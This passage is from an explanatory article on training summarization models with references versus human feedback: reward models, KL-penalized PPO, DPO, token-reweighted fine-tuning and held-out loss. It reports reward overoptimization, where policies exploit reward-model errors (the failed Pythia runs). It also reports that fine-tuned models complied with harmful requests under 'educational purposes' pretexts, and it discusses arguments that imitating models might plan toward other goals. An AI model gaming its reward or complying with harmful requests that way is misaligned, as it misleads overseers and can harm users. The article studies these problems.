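Here σ turns the difference between the two rewards into the probability that a person prefers y₁. If the reward for y₁ is higher by 1, that probability is 73%, and the loss is 0.31 if the person did prefer y₁ and 1.31 if not. This step also maximizes a likelihood, but it is the likelihood of people's choices between summaries instead of the likelihood of human-written summaries.

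The resulting reward model detects errors that barely affect word overlap. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a reference ("she left him" for "he left her"), the larger model gave the original a higher reward 97.2% of the time. When labelers made small improvements to summaries, it scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred that version 84.1% of the time. The model is also biased toward longer summaries. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

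To train the policy, they used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy gradient method that limits how much each batch of samples can change the model. The reward model scores only complete summaries. A further network, the value function, predicts the final reward from a partial summary and so provides a baseline at each token. The full reward has a second term:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

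where p₀ is the supervised model that the policy started from and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy gives a summary a much higher probability than the supervised model does, it pays for the difference. Averaged over the policy's samples, the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the policy to the supervised model. It discourages the policy from always writing the same thing, and it keeps the summaries similar to those on which people trained the reward model.

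### The best policy under the penalty

The optimum has a simple form. Leaving out x, the quantity to maximize is

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p₀(y)]

Since r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into

−β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

Now let Z be the sum of p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all summaries, and define q(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which is a proper probability distribution. The expression becomes

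β log Z − β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

Z does not depend on the policy, and the remaining sum is a KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q. So the best policy multiplies each summary's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

In the beach example, with β = 0.5, the factor is e² = 7.39 for A and B and 1 for C.

| | Starting probability | Reward | Product | Best policy |
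| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, faithful | 0.50 | 1 | 3.69 | 0.675 |
| B, faithful paraphrase | 0.20 | 1 | 1.48 | 0.270 |
| C, invents a picnic | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.055 |

The probability of the invented picnic falls almost to zero, while A and B keep their ratio of five to two. This policy is worse at predicting human summaries than the one it started from, and its average loss rises from 1.03 to 1.33 nats. Human-written references still matter because the starting probabilities come from training on them. If the supervised model gives a summary zero probability, no finite reward can raise it.

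### Too much optimization

The same formula shows how errors in the reward grow. If the reward model overrates a summary by 0.5, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 makes that summary e¹, or about 2.7, times too probable relative to the others. At β = 0.05, the value in Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. PPO doesn't reach the exact optimum, but it moves toward it.

To test how far they could optimize against a reward model, the researchers trained policies against an earlier one with penalties of different strengths, then asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with the references. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising, but the labelers' actual preference for the summaries fell.

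They ran a related test without training a policy. In best-of-N selection, a supervised model writes N summaries and a scoring rule selects the highest-scoring one. The KL divergence from the supervised model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 6.6 for N = 2,048, the largest value they tried. Their final PPO policies were at 14 and 18 nats. With selection by ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller N and at a much lower level than with selection by a reward model. ROUGE agreed with labelers only about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from supervised models, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the policy trained on human feedback.

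These results date from 2020 and come from models that are small by today's standards, so the point at which optimization became harmful is a poor guide to current reward models. But the mechanism doesn't depend on model size. Optimizing any reward with errors favors the summaries it overrates, and a weaker penalty strengthens this effect.

### Two directions of KL divergence

Likelihood training and reward training both minimize a KL divergence, but in opposite directions. Likelihood training on references minimizes the forward divergence, from the human distribution h to the model p, Σ h log (h/p). Reward training, in the derivation above, minimizes the reverse divergence, from the model to a target q, Σ p log (p/q). The first averages over human summaries and the second over the model's own, so they penalize different mistakes heavily.

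| Model | Forward, from humans to model | Reverse, from model to humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always writes A | Infinite | 0.69 |
| Matches humans 90% of the time, otherwise writes gibberish no person would | 0.11 | Infinite |

Pang and He describe this as a contrast between recall and precision. A model with high recall can produce everything people write, and one with high precision produces only things people would write. They argue that a user who wants one good summary cares about precision. But the reverse direction, measured against human writers, does not exclude the picnic, because 30% of writers in the example included it. Excluding it requires a reward that scores B above C.

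### Fine-tuning rewritten as a policy gradient

Training on references can itself be written as a policy gradient. Let 1(y = y\*) be 1 if a sampled summary is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. Then

∇ log p(y\* | x) = Σ p(y | x) × [1(y = y\*) / p(y | x)] × ∇ log p(y | x)

Every term in the sum is zero except the reference's, where the two probabilities cancel. The term in square brackets takes the place of the reward, so supervised fine-tuning acts like reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/p for reproducing the reference word for word and zero otherwise, where p is the reference's likelihood. For the reference "going to the beach", whose likelihood was 0.032, the policy would receive a reward of about 31 in 3.2% of its samples.

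Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, attribute the tendency of fine-tuned models to do poorly on new problems to the factor 1/p. They argue that when a reference is improbable, the reward becomes huge and training becomes unstable. The equation is exact, but this argument overstates the problem. The reward is large only when the model would rarely sample the reference, and the two effects cancel. The gradient on a reference token's score is still 1 − p, which is largest for improbable tokens but never above 1.

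Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies the loss on each reference token by the token's current probability p, treating that weight as a constant when computing the gradient. Because p ∇ log p = ∇p, this is the same as maximizing the sum of the token probabilities instead of the sum of their logarithms. The gradient with respect to a reference token's logit shrinks from 1 − p to p(1 − p).

| Reference token | Probability | Push, ordinary fine-tuning | Push, DFT |
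| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| going | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| to | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| the | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| beach | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| a name not in the post | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

DFT all but ignores the unsupported name. It would treat a correct but surprising name in the same way.

### GOLD

Pang and He had arrived at almost the same update five years earlier, and they tested it on summaries. They started from the policy gradient and asked how to use it without sampling. The available texts come from people, so an estimate of the policy's average reward has to weight each token by the policy's probability divided by the probability that a person would write it. Nobody knows the second number. Pang and He treat all references as equally likely, which turns it into a constant, and the weight becomes the policy's own probability. Their method, GOLD, multiplies this by an estimate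 Q of the reward from that token onward:

update for token t = p(y\*ₜ) × Qₜ × ∇ log p(y\*ₜ)

Here p(y\*ₜ) is the token's probability given the document and the earlier reference tokens. In the simplest version, Q is always 1, and the update matches DFT's apart from some safeguards, such as a minimum weight. The other versions take Q from a model already fine-tuned on the references. One of them sums the probabilities that model assigns to the token and the next few, so Q is higher for passages typical of what people write. The table shows results for See and colleagues' network on CNN/DailyMail.

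| Training | ROUGE-2 | Perplexity on references |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | 17.10 | 20.1 |
| GOLD, Q = 1 | 17.16 | 133.1 |
| GOLD, Q from summed log-probabilities | 17.31 | 143.6 |
| GOLD, Q from summed probabilities | 17.81 | 29.8 |

The version closest to DFT barely improved ROUGE, and most of the improvement came from the estimated rewards. With pretrained BART, the best version raised ROUGE-2 from 21.28 to 22.09 on CNN/DailyMail and from 22.08 to 22.58 on XSum.

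Perplexity got worse every time, even though ROUGE also compares the output with a reference. GOLD makes the model nearly certain of tokens it already predicts well and leaves the hard ones improbable, and a few very improbable tokens are enough to raise perplexity sharply. Concentrating probability this way also makes sampling less harmful to the summaries. When the researchers sampled each token from the 20 most probable instead of always taking the top one, ROUGE-2 fell from 17.40 to 11.23 after likelihood training, but only from 18.51 to 16.57 after GOLD.

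In a human comparison on 200 CNN/DailyMail articles, GOLD's summary won 37.5% of the time and lost 24.5%, with the rest tied. Workers chose the summary closer in meaning to the reference, without seeing the article. The test therefore shows that GOLD recovers more of the reference's content, but it doesn't measure whether GOLD's summaries are more faithful to the article.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning and its successors

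The recent evidence comes mostly from mathematics. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100,000 worked solutions and tested them on five sets of problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.3% accuracy before fine-tuning, 23.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.2% after DFT. On factual questions, however, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. DFT does little to teach a model new facts when the model gives them a low probability.

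Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, generalized this to losses of the form (1 − p^α)/α, which approach −log p as α goes to 0 and equal 1 − p, in effect DFT, at α = 1. The gradient on a reference token's logit has magnitude p^α (1 − p), so a larger α gives less weight to improbable tokens. The best α depended on how well the model could predict the training texts before it was trained on them.

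| Task | Average token probability before training | Model tested | Score with −log p | Score with −p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.76–0.81 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medical questions | about 0.50 | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Reading words drawn in keyboard characters | about 0.01 | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 0.0 |

For mathematics, dropping tokens with probability below 0.2 from the ordinary loss worked about as well as −p. The gain therefore comes from ignoring improbable tokens, much as loss truncation drops improbable references.

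Sharpening may account for part of DFT's advantage. Averaged over many writers, the objective is Σ h_v p_v, where h_v is the share of people who continue with token v. It is largest when the most common token gets all the probability. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves the same limit step by step. If each round of training reached its optimum, the new probabilities would be proportional to the old ones times the human frequencies. If three possible tokens A, B and C started at their human shares of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, their probabilities would be 0.66, 0.11 and 0.24 after one round, and 0.92, 0.01 and 0.07 after four. The faithful paraphrase (B) loses probability faster than the picnic (C) because DFT weights a continuation by how common it is, regardless of whether it is true.

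Their experiments fit this account. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 10,000 solutions and sampled eight answers to each problem. DFT had a higher average accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning, 35.9% against 33.9%, but it solved only 49.8% of the problems at least once, against 57.5%. The gap in average accuracy is much smaller than in the earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues, who sampled at a temperature of 1.0, where a less concentrated model makes more random errors. Hu and colleagues used 0.7. The two experiments also differ in the amount of training data and the learning rate, so temperature is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

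Many variants have appeared since. *InfoSFT*, *PriFT* and others describe them as different weights on the ordinary token loss. The table combines the lists in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) and *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026).

| Method | Weight on a reference token | Emphasis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | None beyond the loss itself |
| Focal loss | (1 − p)^γ | Improbable tokens |
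| DFT | p | Probable tokens |
| TALR | p^(1/τ), with a minimum | Probable tokens, to a degree set by τ |
| TrimSFT | Highest in a middle band | Tokens the model has half learned |
| EAFT | Entropy over the 20 likeliest tokens, divided by log 20 | Places where the model is unsure |

*InfoSFT* (2026) argues that training should fit the whole population of expert answers instead of the one answer in the dataset. With enough data, ordinary likelihood does this, but DFT does not. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes GEM, a method that uses the reverse KL divergence but adds an entropy term to keep the outputs varied.

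*PriFT* (2026) takes the weights from a frozen copy of the model as it was before fine-tuning, which stops the runaway sharpening. Hu and colleagues show that the optimum is then fixed and equals, after rescaling, the human frequency of each token times its probability under the frozen copy. This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with the frozen copy's probability in place of exp(reward/β). They also show the frozen copy the correct answer to each problem, so that it gives more weight to steps that lead there. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B this raised average accuracy to 42.7%, compared with 38.7% for PriFT, and the share of problems solved at least once to 64.7%. In summarization, only the reference could be shown in place of a correct answer, and the frozen copy would then favor whatever the reference contains, including any details that are not in the document.

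## Human comparisons of the two training signals

The best-known test of whether human feedback improves on references is still OpenAI's 2020 experiment. Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on the TL;DR references. They then trained the 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameter models further against reward models built from 64,832 human comparisons. In the evaluation, labelers saw a Reddit post with a model's summary and one by the post's author, and chose the better summary. The feedback models had already learned from the references, so the experiment measures what feedback adds to likelihood training.

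### Results on Reddit posts

Labelers preferred the smaller feedback model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a supervised model ten times as large only 43% of the time, and those of the larger feedback model about 70% of the time.

Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. The larger feedback model got a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the references. It also did better on accuracy, coherence and especially coverage (how much of the post's important information a summary includes).

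The summaries of the beach post illustrate the difference. The supervised model's summary included the man's trip to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and his question about what to bring and do. The feedback model's summary left out how they met, but kept his "Thanks!" at the end and included that this is his first ever date, that it is tomorrow, that they are cycling there and that he is nervous.

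On these evaluations, two labelers agreed only 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, each labeler would pick the better summary about 84% of the time, so a model that always wrote the better summary would win only about 84% of comparisons. A win rate of 70% would therefore mean that the model wrote the better summary more than 70% of the time.

### Why a perfect imitator wins half the time

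If a model learned the distribution of human-written summaries exactly and sampled from it, its summary and the reference would be two draws from the same distribution, and labelers would prefer each half the time. For a model that samples its summaries, better likelihood training brings the win rate against the references closer to 50%, but not past it.

Decoding can overcome this limit. In the earlier example, half of all writers summarize the beach post with A, 20% write the equally good B, and 30% write C, which includes a picnic that isn't in the post. A perfect imitator that always outputs its most probable summary writes A. It beats the reference in the 30% of cases where the reference is C and ties in the rest, so it wins 65% of the time if labelers break ties at random. The policy trained on the KL-penalized reward in that example would win 62% of the time when sampled, because it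 still occasionally writes C.

The supervised models in the experiment also chose the most probable token at every step, so people could have preferred their summaries to the references more than 50% of the time. But people preferred the references to the largest model's summaries more often than the reverse.

### Adjusting for length

The feedback models wrote longer summaries than the references, and labelers tended to prefer longer summaries. To control for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts which of two summaries labelers prefer, based on which models wrote them and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the estimated preference when the summaries are equally long.

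Controlling for summary length with a regression lowers the larger feedback model's win rate against the references from about 70% to about 65%. Length explains about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size. The regression assumes that extra length helps every model equally, which may not be true. However, the researchers also compared summaries within narrow ranges of length, and the feedback model beat both the supervised model and the references in every range.

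Perhaps not all of the length effect should be removed. A summary that uses its 48 tokens to cover more of the post may be better, and the task did not specify how to trade brevity against coverage.

### Transfer to news articles

The researchers then had the Reddit models summarize CNN/DailyMail articles without any training on news. The table gives average quality on the seven-point scale for models with 6.7 billion parameters.

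| Summaries | Average length in characters | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model with example summaries in its prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| Supervised on Reddit references | 127 | 4.41 |
| Reddit references, then feedback | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news references | 300 | 5.40 |
| News references | 314 | 5.54 |

The feedback model comes close to the model trained on news references, with summaries little more than half as long. Supervised training on Reddit, by contrast, left the model slightly worse at news than a pretrained model with a few examples. (At 1.3 billion parameters it was slightly better, 4.26 against 4.11.)

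Stiennon and colleagues suggest that longer summaries would have raised the feedback model's score. Among the model's summaries, each additional 100 characters was associated with a score 0.87 points higher. Extrapolating this trend to 300 characters gives a score of 6.3, well above that of the references. But the lengths of the model's summaries have a standard deviation of only 30 characters, so 300 is about four standard deviations above their average, and the estimate is mostly guesswork.

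### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment did not compare feedback and references at equal cost, because the researchers found it too expensive to commission new references as well. At the pace of Zhang and colleagues' freelancers, labelers would have written 4,000 to 5,000 references per thousand hours. Nobody knows how far a model trained on those references would have closed the gap.

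In the comments on *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), a LessWrong post about the experiment, Rohin Shah points out that the references vary in quality, so beating them does not make a model superhuman. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, objects that the same labelers apparently supplied the training comparisons and judged the final summaries. Those labelers should tend to prefer summaries from a model trained on their own preferences.

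This objection is fair, but the researchers had trained the labelers to apply a shared standard rather than rely purely on their own taste. On the final evaluations, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. The result therefore probably holds for the researchers' idea of a good summary, though some readers may have a different one.

Nostalgebraist also asks how much of the gain requires reinforcement learning, since researchers could add human judgments to the dataset and otherwise keep training by likelihood. The *SLiC-HF* experiment comes close to testing this. Fine-tuning on summaries that people preferred raised the win rate against references by much less than feedback did in the OpenAI experiment, although the two experiments used different models and judges.

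### A replication with open models

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the whole procedure with Pythia, a family of openly available models, in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used OpenAI's published references and comparisons, with four random seeds for each of three model sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters). They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, instead of people to judge the summaries.

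Training on feedback again beat supervised training, and the gains grew with model size. GPT-3.5 judged summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter feedback model better than the references nearly 80% of the time. Feedback models also had higher win rates than supervised models at every summary length.

The replication partly addresses nostalgebraist's objection, since GPT-3.5 had not supplied the training comparisons. But it can't confirm the size of the human preference, because the feedback models' win rate rose with summary length, and Huang and colleagues could not tell whether the longer summaries were better or GPT-3.5 favored length itself.

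Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs reached higher rewards than the other runs of that size, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. The policies had started running words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The reward model of this size agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 77% for the largest reward model.

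### Why judging samples helps

It is not obvious why training a reward model first should help. A reward model learns only from people's comparisons, so it can't contain more information about their preferences than the comparisons do, and sampling summaries from the policy adds none. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues ask why researchers don't train the policy directly on the human data.

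One way to do so is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the reward as β log(p/p₀), where p₀ is the starting probability, plus a constant that is the same for all summaries of a post. DPO puts this expression into the reward model's loss, where the constant cancels:

loss = −log σ(β log [p(y₁)/p₀(y₁)] − β log [p(y₂)/p₀(y₂)])

where y₁ is the summary people preferred. The policy can then learn from a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model and without generating anything. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if policies and reward models can represent the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum, both routes lead to the same policy.

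In practice they do not. The researchers trained Pythia models on TL;DR in two ways, starting from the same supervised model:

1. The offline version applied DPO to the human comparisons.
2. The online version trained a reward model on those comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post, and applied DPO to the summaries with the highest and lowest rewards.

Everything else was the same, including the number of training steps. GPT-4o judged summaries of 600 test posts, and the online version won 10 to 12 percentage points more often. The gap stayed about the same when training used smaller fractions of the comparisons. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without using any new human data.

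Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A network needs fewer examples to learn a simple judging rule, and the search for a policy then has to consider only policies that are optimal under some simple rule. Offline training searches through all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but are optimal only under complicated rules. The researchers found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the policy's size, which supports their explanation.

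If this is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. In a test with two-word summaries, which take little planning, online training gained only about one point. When the goal was a high ROUGE-L score, it gained nothing, because judging a summary by its overlap with a reference requires knowing the reference.

The first result is more informative than the second. A reward model without access to a new post's reference can't predict ROUGE well, and almost any theory of why reward models help would predict this failure. However, the two-word test changed more than length, since GPT-4o also wrote the summaries and chose the winners that the models trained on.

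Both versions in this experiment learned from comparisons, so it does not directly explain why comparisons beat references. Another result in the paper bears on references. Suppose a model treats each reference y\* as the winner and one of its own samples as the loser, raising the log-probability of the first and lowering that of the second with equal weight. The average update is

∇ log p(y\*) − Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y)

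The sum is zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline from a reward changes nothing on average. This leaves ordinary likelihood training with extra noise. Sampling therefore adds nothing by itself, but it becomes useful when a judge can tell the model's better summaries from its worse ones.

### Generalization and forgetting

Supervised training on Reddit helped little or slightly hurt performance on news articles, while training on feedback helped a lot. Since 2025 many researchers have asked whether supervised fine-tuning generally teaches a narrow habit at the expense of other abilities, while reinforcement learning teaches something that transfers. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. One exception is *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), a study of legal translation in which reinforcement learning consistently beat supervised fine-tuning.

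The debate's slogan, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", comes from a 2025 experiment by Chu and colleagues. SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning. In one task, a card game, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training. Models trained with SFT fail when these cards instead count as 11, 12 and 13.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and traced it to the training prompts. They ran a similar test with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, giving the moves new names but scoring answers by the old ones. The supervised models did about as well as before, because they still knew how to play and had learned to ignore instructions that never varied. Once the researchers varied the rules during training, the models followed new ones. Adding worked reasoning to the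 examples also helped with harder puzzles, and the combination matched or beat reinforcement learning.

That reasoning came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same puzzles, and the researchers kept only its correct answers. Supervised training therefore copied reasoning that reinforcement learning had produced. Lin and colleagues also caution that their results may not extend to open-ended writing.

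Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that both the amount of training and the quality of the examples matter. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics, then tested it on other subjects.

| Training examples | Competition mathematics | Coding | Science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Checked solutions with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
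| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Solutions of lower quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |

Training on the good examples improved performance in subjects it did not cover, but only after eight passes through the data. After one pass, gains outside mathematics were small and some scores had fallen, so a short experiment would have underestimated supervised training. The poor examples hurt performance everywhere. The good examples also had a drawback, since models trained on long reasoning complied with harmful requests more often, sometimes after justifying it with phrases such as "for educational purposes".

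A model that masters a new task can still lose old abilities, a separate problem called forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better. Across both methods, the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

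Their explanation is that reinforcement learning reweights outputs the model already produces, so among the many ways to solve a task it tends to find one close to the original model. Supervised training pulls the model toward whatever the examples contain. In the image experiment, the researchers could compute the correct labels that required the smallest change to the model, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. By this account, the loss function matters less than how far the target texts are from what the model would have written.

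*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) makes a related criticism of an earlier comparison between the two directions of KL divergence. Only one objective's target contained the model's old behavior, so the difference in forgetting did not come from the objectives alone.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines the internals of a Qwen model of the same size. The model learned science questions faster with supervised training than with reinforcement learning, but supervised training disrupted more of the attention heads that its earlier abilities depended on.

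The strongest challenge to this view comes from Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), who argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the forgetting results from choosing training settings only for performance on the new task. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced performance on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more on a set of older tasks. In another experiment, supervised training of a Llama model matched reinforcement learning on new questions with essentially no forgetting.

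Shenfeld and colleagues also varied their settings widely, so tuning may not explain the whole gap in forgetting that they found. Joshi and colleagues did not repeat Shenfeld's mathematics experiment, where the gap was largest. Still, greater forgetting after supervised training is weak evidence against the method unless the researchers tuned both methods to preserve old abilities. None of these studies tests summarization, and the older Reddit-to-news comparison is still the most direct evidence for that task.

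### Imitation and evaluation

The choice between references and judgments also matters for AI safety. Paul Christiano, who worked on the OpenAI experiment, discusses it in the Arbital essay *Against mimicry*, which is about machines that predict what their user would do and then do it. Such a machine is attractive mainly because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which rules out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand.

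He thinks the guarantee fails when the machine can't match the person exactly. Suppose a person stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot can knock them over just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack them. The person wants the robot to stack them, even slowly, but by many measures it imitates the person best if it knocks them over every time. The KL divergence from the robot to the person is then log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, while for slow stacking it is infinite, because the person never stacks slowly. Maximizing likelihood also favors failure, since knocking the blocks over is the only human behavior that the robot can make more probable.

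When Ren and colleagues trained weaker models on long reasoning, the models copied its length without getting much better at solving problems. A summarizer that can't follow a long document as well as its author can might likewise learn the references' tone more easily than their accuracy.

The quality of the demonstrations also limits imitation. Christiano suggests that people could produce better ones with help from an AI system, which another system would then learn to imitate. But someone still has to demonstrate the task, and a reader can often tell which of two summaries is better without being able to write either. Stiennon and colleagues expect feedback to work better than imitation where good demonstrations take great skill or a long time.

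Researchers disagree about how safe imitation would be in very capable systems. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to six arguments that an advanced learner trained to imitate people could cause human extinction. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that human decisions come from planning, so a model that imitates them well may learn to plan, and might do so for a goal other than the person's. That concern applies mainly to imitating decisions, and imitating summaries of Reddit posts requires much less planning.

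Training on rewards removes the limit that references impose, but the policy then depends on the judge, which can be wrong even before anyone optimizes against it. In one example from the OpenAI experiment, a woman fears that she will cry while trying on wedding dresses and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary wrongly states that she is unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but omits most of the post. Four of seven labelers chose the inaccurate one. A reward model trained on such choices would sometimes reward errors. The failed Pythia runs show how much worse the results can be when training leads a policy to produce text that the reward model overrates.

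Christiano considers maximizing a rater's score the sensible fallback when imitation fails, but he would still like to repair imitation because maximization has its own dangers. The KL penalty combines the two approaches by keeping the policy near a model that imitates people while the reward improves the summaries. The OpenAI policies that beat the references ended 14 and 18 nats from their supervised models, while the two failed Pythia runs ended about 50 and 85 nats away. Even a well-chosen penalty can't correct for errors that the judge misses. For tasks that people find hard to evaluate, Stiennon and colleagues propose training AI systems to help people evaluate them.

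## Why a model can predict references well and still write poor summaries

A model that matched the human distribution exactly would write as well as people do, but no trained model matches it exactly. Researchers often compare imperfect models by their held-out loss, the average loss on references kept out of training. The model with the lower loss does not necessarily write better summaries, because held-out loss measures how well a model continues a person's text, while a user reads text that the model wrote alone.

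### A model that writes junk 99% of the time

Take a good summarizer p and a generator q that produces random words. Build a third model m that uses p for 1% of its summaries and q for the other 99%. The likelihood it gives to a reference is

m(y\* | x) = 0.01 p(y\* | x) + 0.99 q(y\* | x)

The probability m(y\* | x) is at least 0.01 p(y\* | x), so the loss of m exceeds the loss of p by at most log 100, or 4.6 nats. If p has a loss of 100 nats on a 40-token reference, m has a loss of at most 104.6, which is less than 5% higher, and perplexity rises from 12.2 to at most 13.7. This limit on the extra loss doesn't grow with length, so on a 400-token reference with the same loss per token, the increase would be under 0.5%.

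*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) makes this argument about images. Even for 32-by-32-pixel images, different models' losses can differ by thousands of nats, so 4.6 nats hardly matters.

The model m can predict references well despite writing poor summaries because the reference supplies the good beginning. The next-token probabilities of m are a weighted average of p's and q's, and the weight shifts toward whichever assigned the preceding text a higher probability. Suppose every word of the reference is ten times as probable under p as under q.

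| Reference words already seen | Weight on the good summarizer |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 99% |

After the first four words of a reference summary, m predicts the rest almost as well as p does. But when m generates a summary on its own, it starts with junk 99 times out of 100, and each junk word shifts more of its weight to q.

If q is a store of excellent summaries instead of a source of junk, m writes well at least 99% of the time and again loses at most 4.6 nats. A model that draws only from the store also writes well but predicts references poorly, because its loss is infinite on any reference the store lacks. Theis and colleagues conclude that likelihood and sample quality are largely independent.

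That is true of all possible models, but training favors some of them over others. If p and q were two parts of one network, likelihood training would quickly shift weight to p, because this would raise the log-likelihood of every reference by 4.6 nats. Theis and colleagues also cite an experiment with small image patches in which models with higher likelihood were better at fooling human observers. All the models in it had been trained to maximize likelihood, and the researchers warn that the correlation may disappear when training objectives differ.

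Milder mixtures are harder to rule out. A model that writes junk for one document in 20 would lower its loss by only 0.05 nats per reference if it stopped, and one that fails on a quarter of documents would lower it by 0.29. Predicting each of a reference's 40 tokens 0.01 nats better would lower the loss by 0.4 nats, more than either fix, though users would care much more about the junk.

### Held-out loss and preference during fine-tuning

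Ordinary fine-tuning has also improved models' answers without improving their loss on held-out ones. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by labelers. The loss on held-out answers stopped improving after one pass through the data, but the researchers trained for 16 passes because this raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. The LIMA project (2023) fine-tuned a large model on only 1,000 examples. Perplexity on held-out answers got worse while the model's own answers got better, so the researchers chose among its saved versions by hand.

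Overconfidence is a likely reason. Suppose that at some point in a summary 70% of people write "beach" and 30% write "sea". A model with these probabilities has an average loss of 0.61 nats there. After many passes through the data, the model might give "beach" 0.99 and "sea" 0.01, which raises the loss to 1.39 nats. Greedy decoding produces "beach" in both cases. Changing the temperature likewise changes the held-out loss without changing any greedy output. A model can therefore become worse at estimating how often people choose each word while its top-ranked words improve.

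Held-out loss is even less reliable for comparing training methods. GOLD raised ROUGE, and the faithfulness reward in the beach post example made the invented picnic rarer, but both made the model worse at predicting references. Held-out loss is probably most useful for comparing models trained on references in the same way and for about the same length of time.

### Exposure bias

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe another reason why good prediction may not produce good writing. Teacher forcing shows a model only human-written prefixes, but the model has to generate from its own. They call this mismatch exposure bias. With the beach post, it could work like this:

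1. In training, the model sees "going to the beach" and learns what people write next.
2. When it writes a summary itself, it produces "going to the mountains" by mistake.
3. The context is now a post about a beach followed by a summary about mountains, a combination that training on accurate references never shows it.
4. The model continues with "and what to pack for the hike", which fits its own mistake better than it fits the post.

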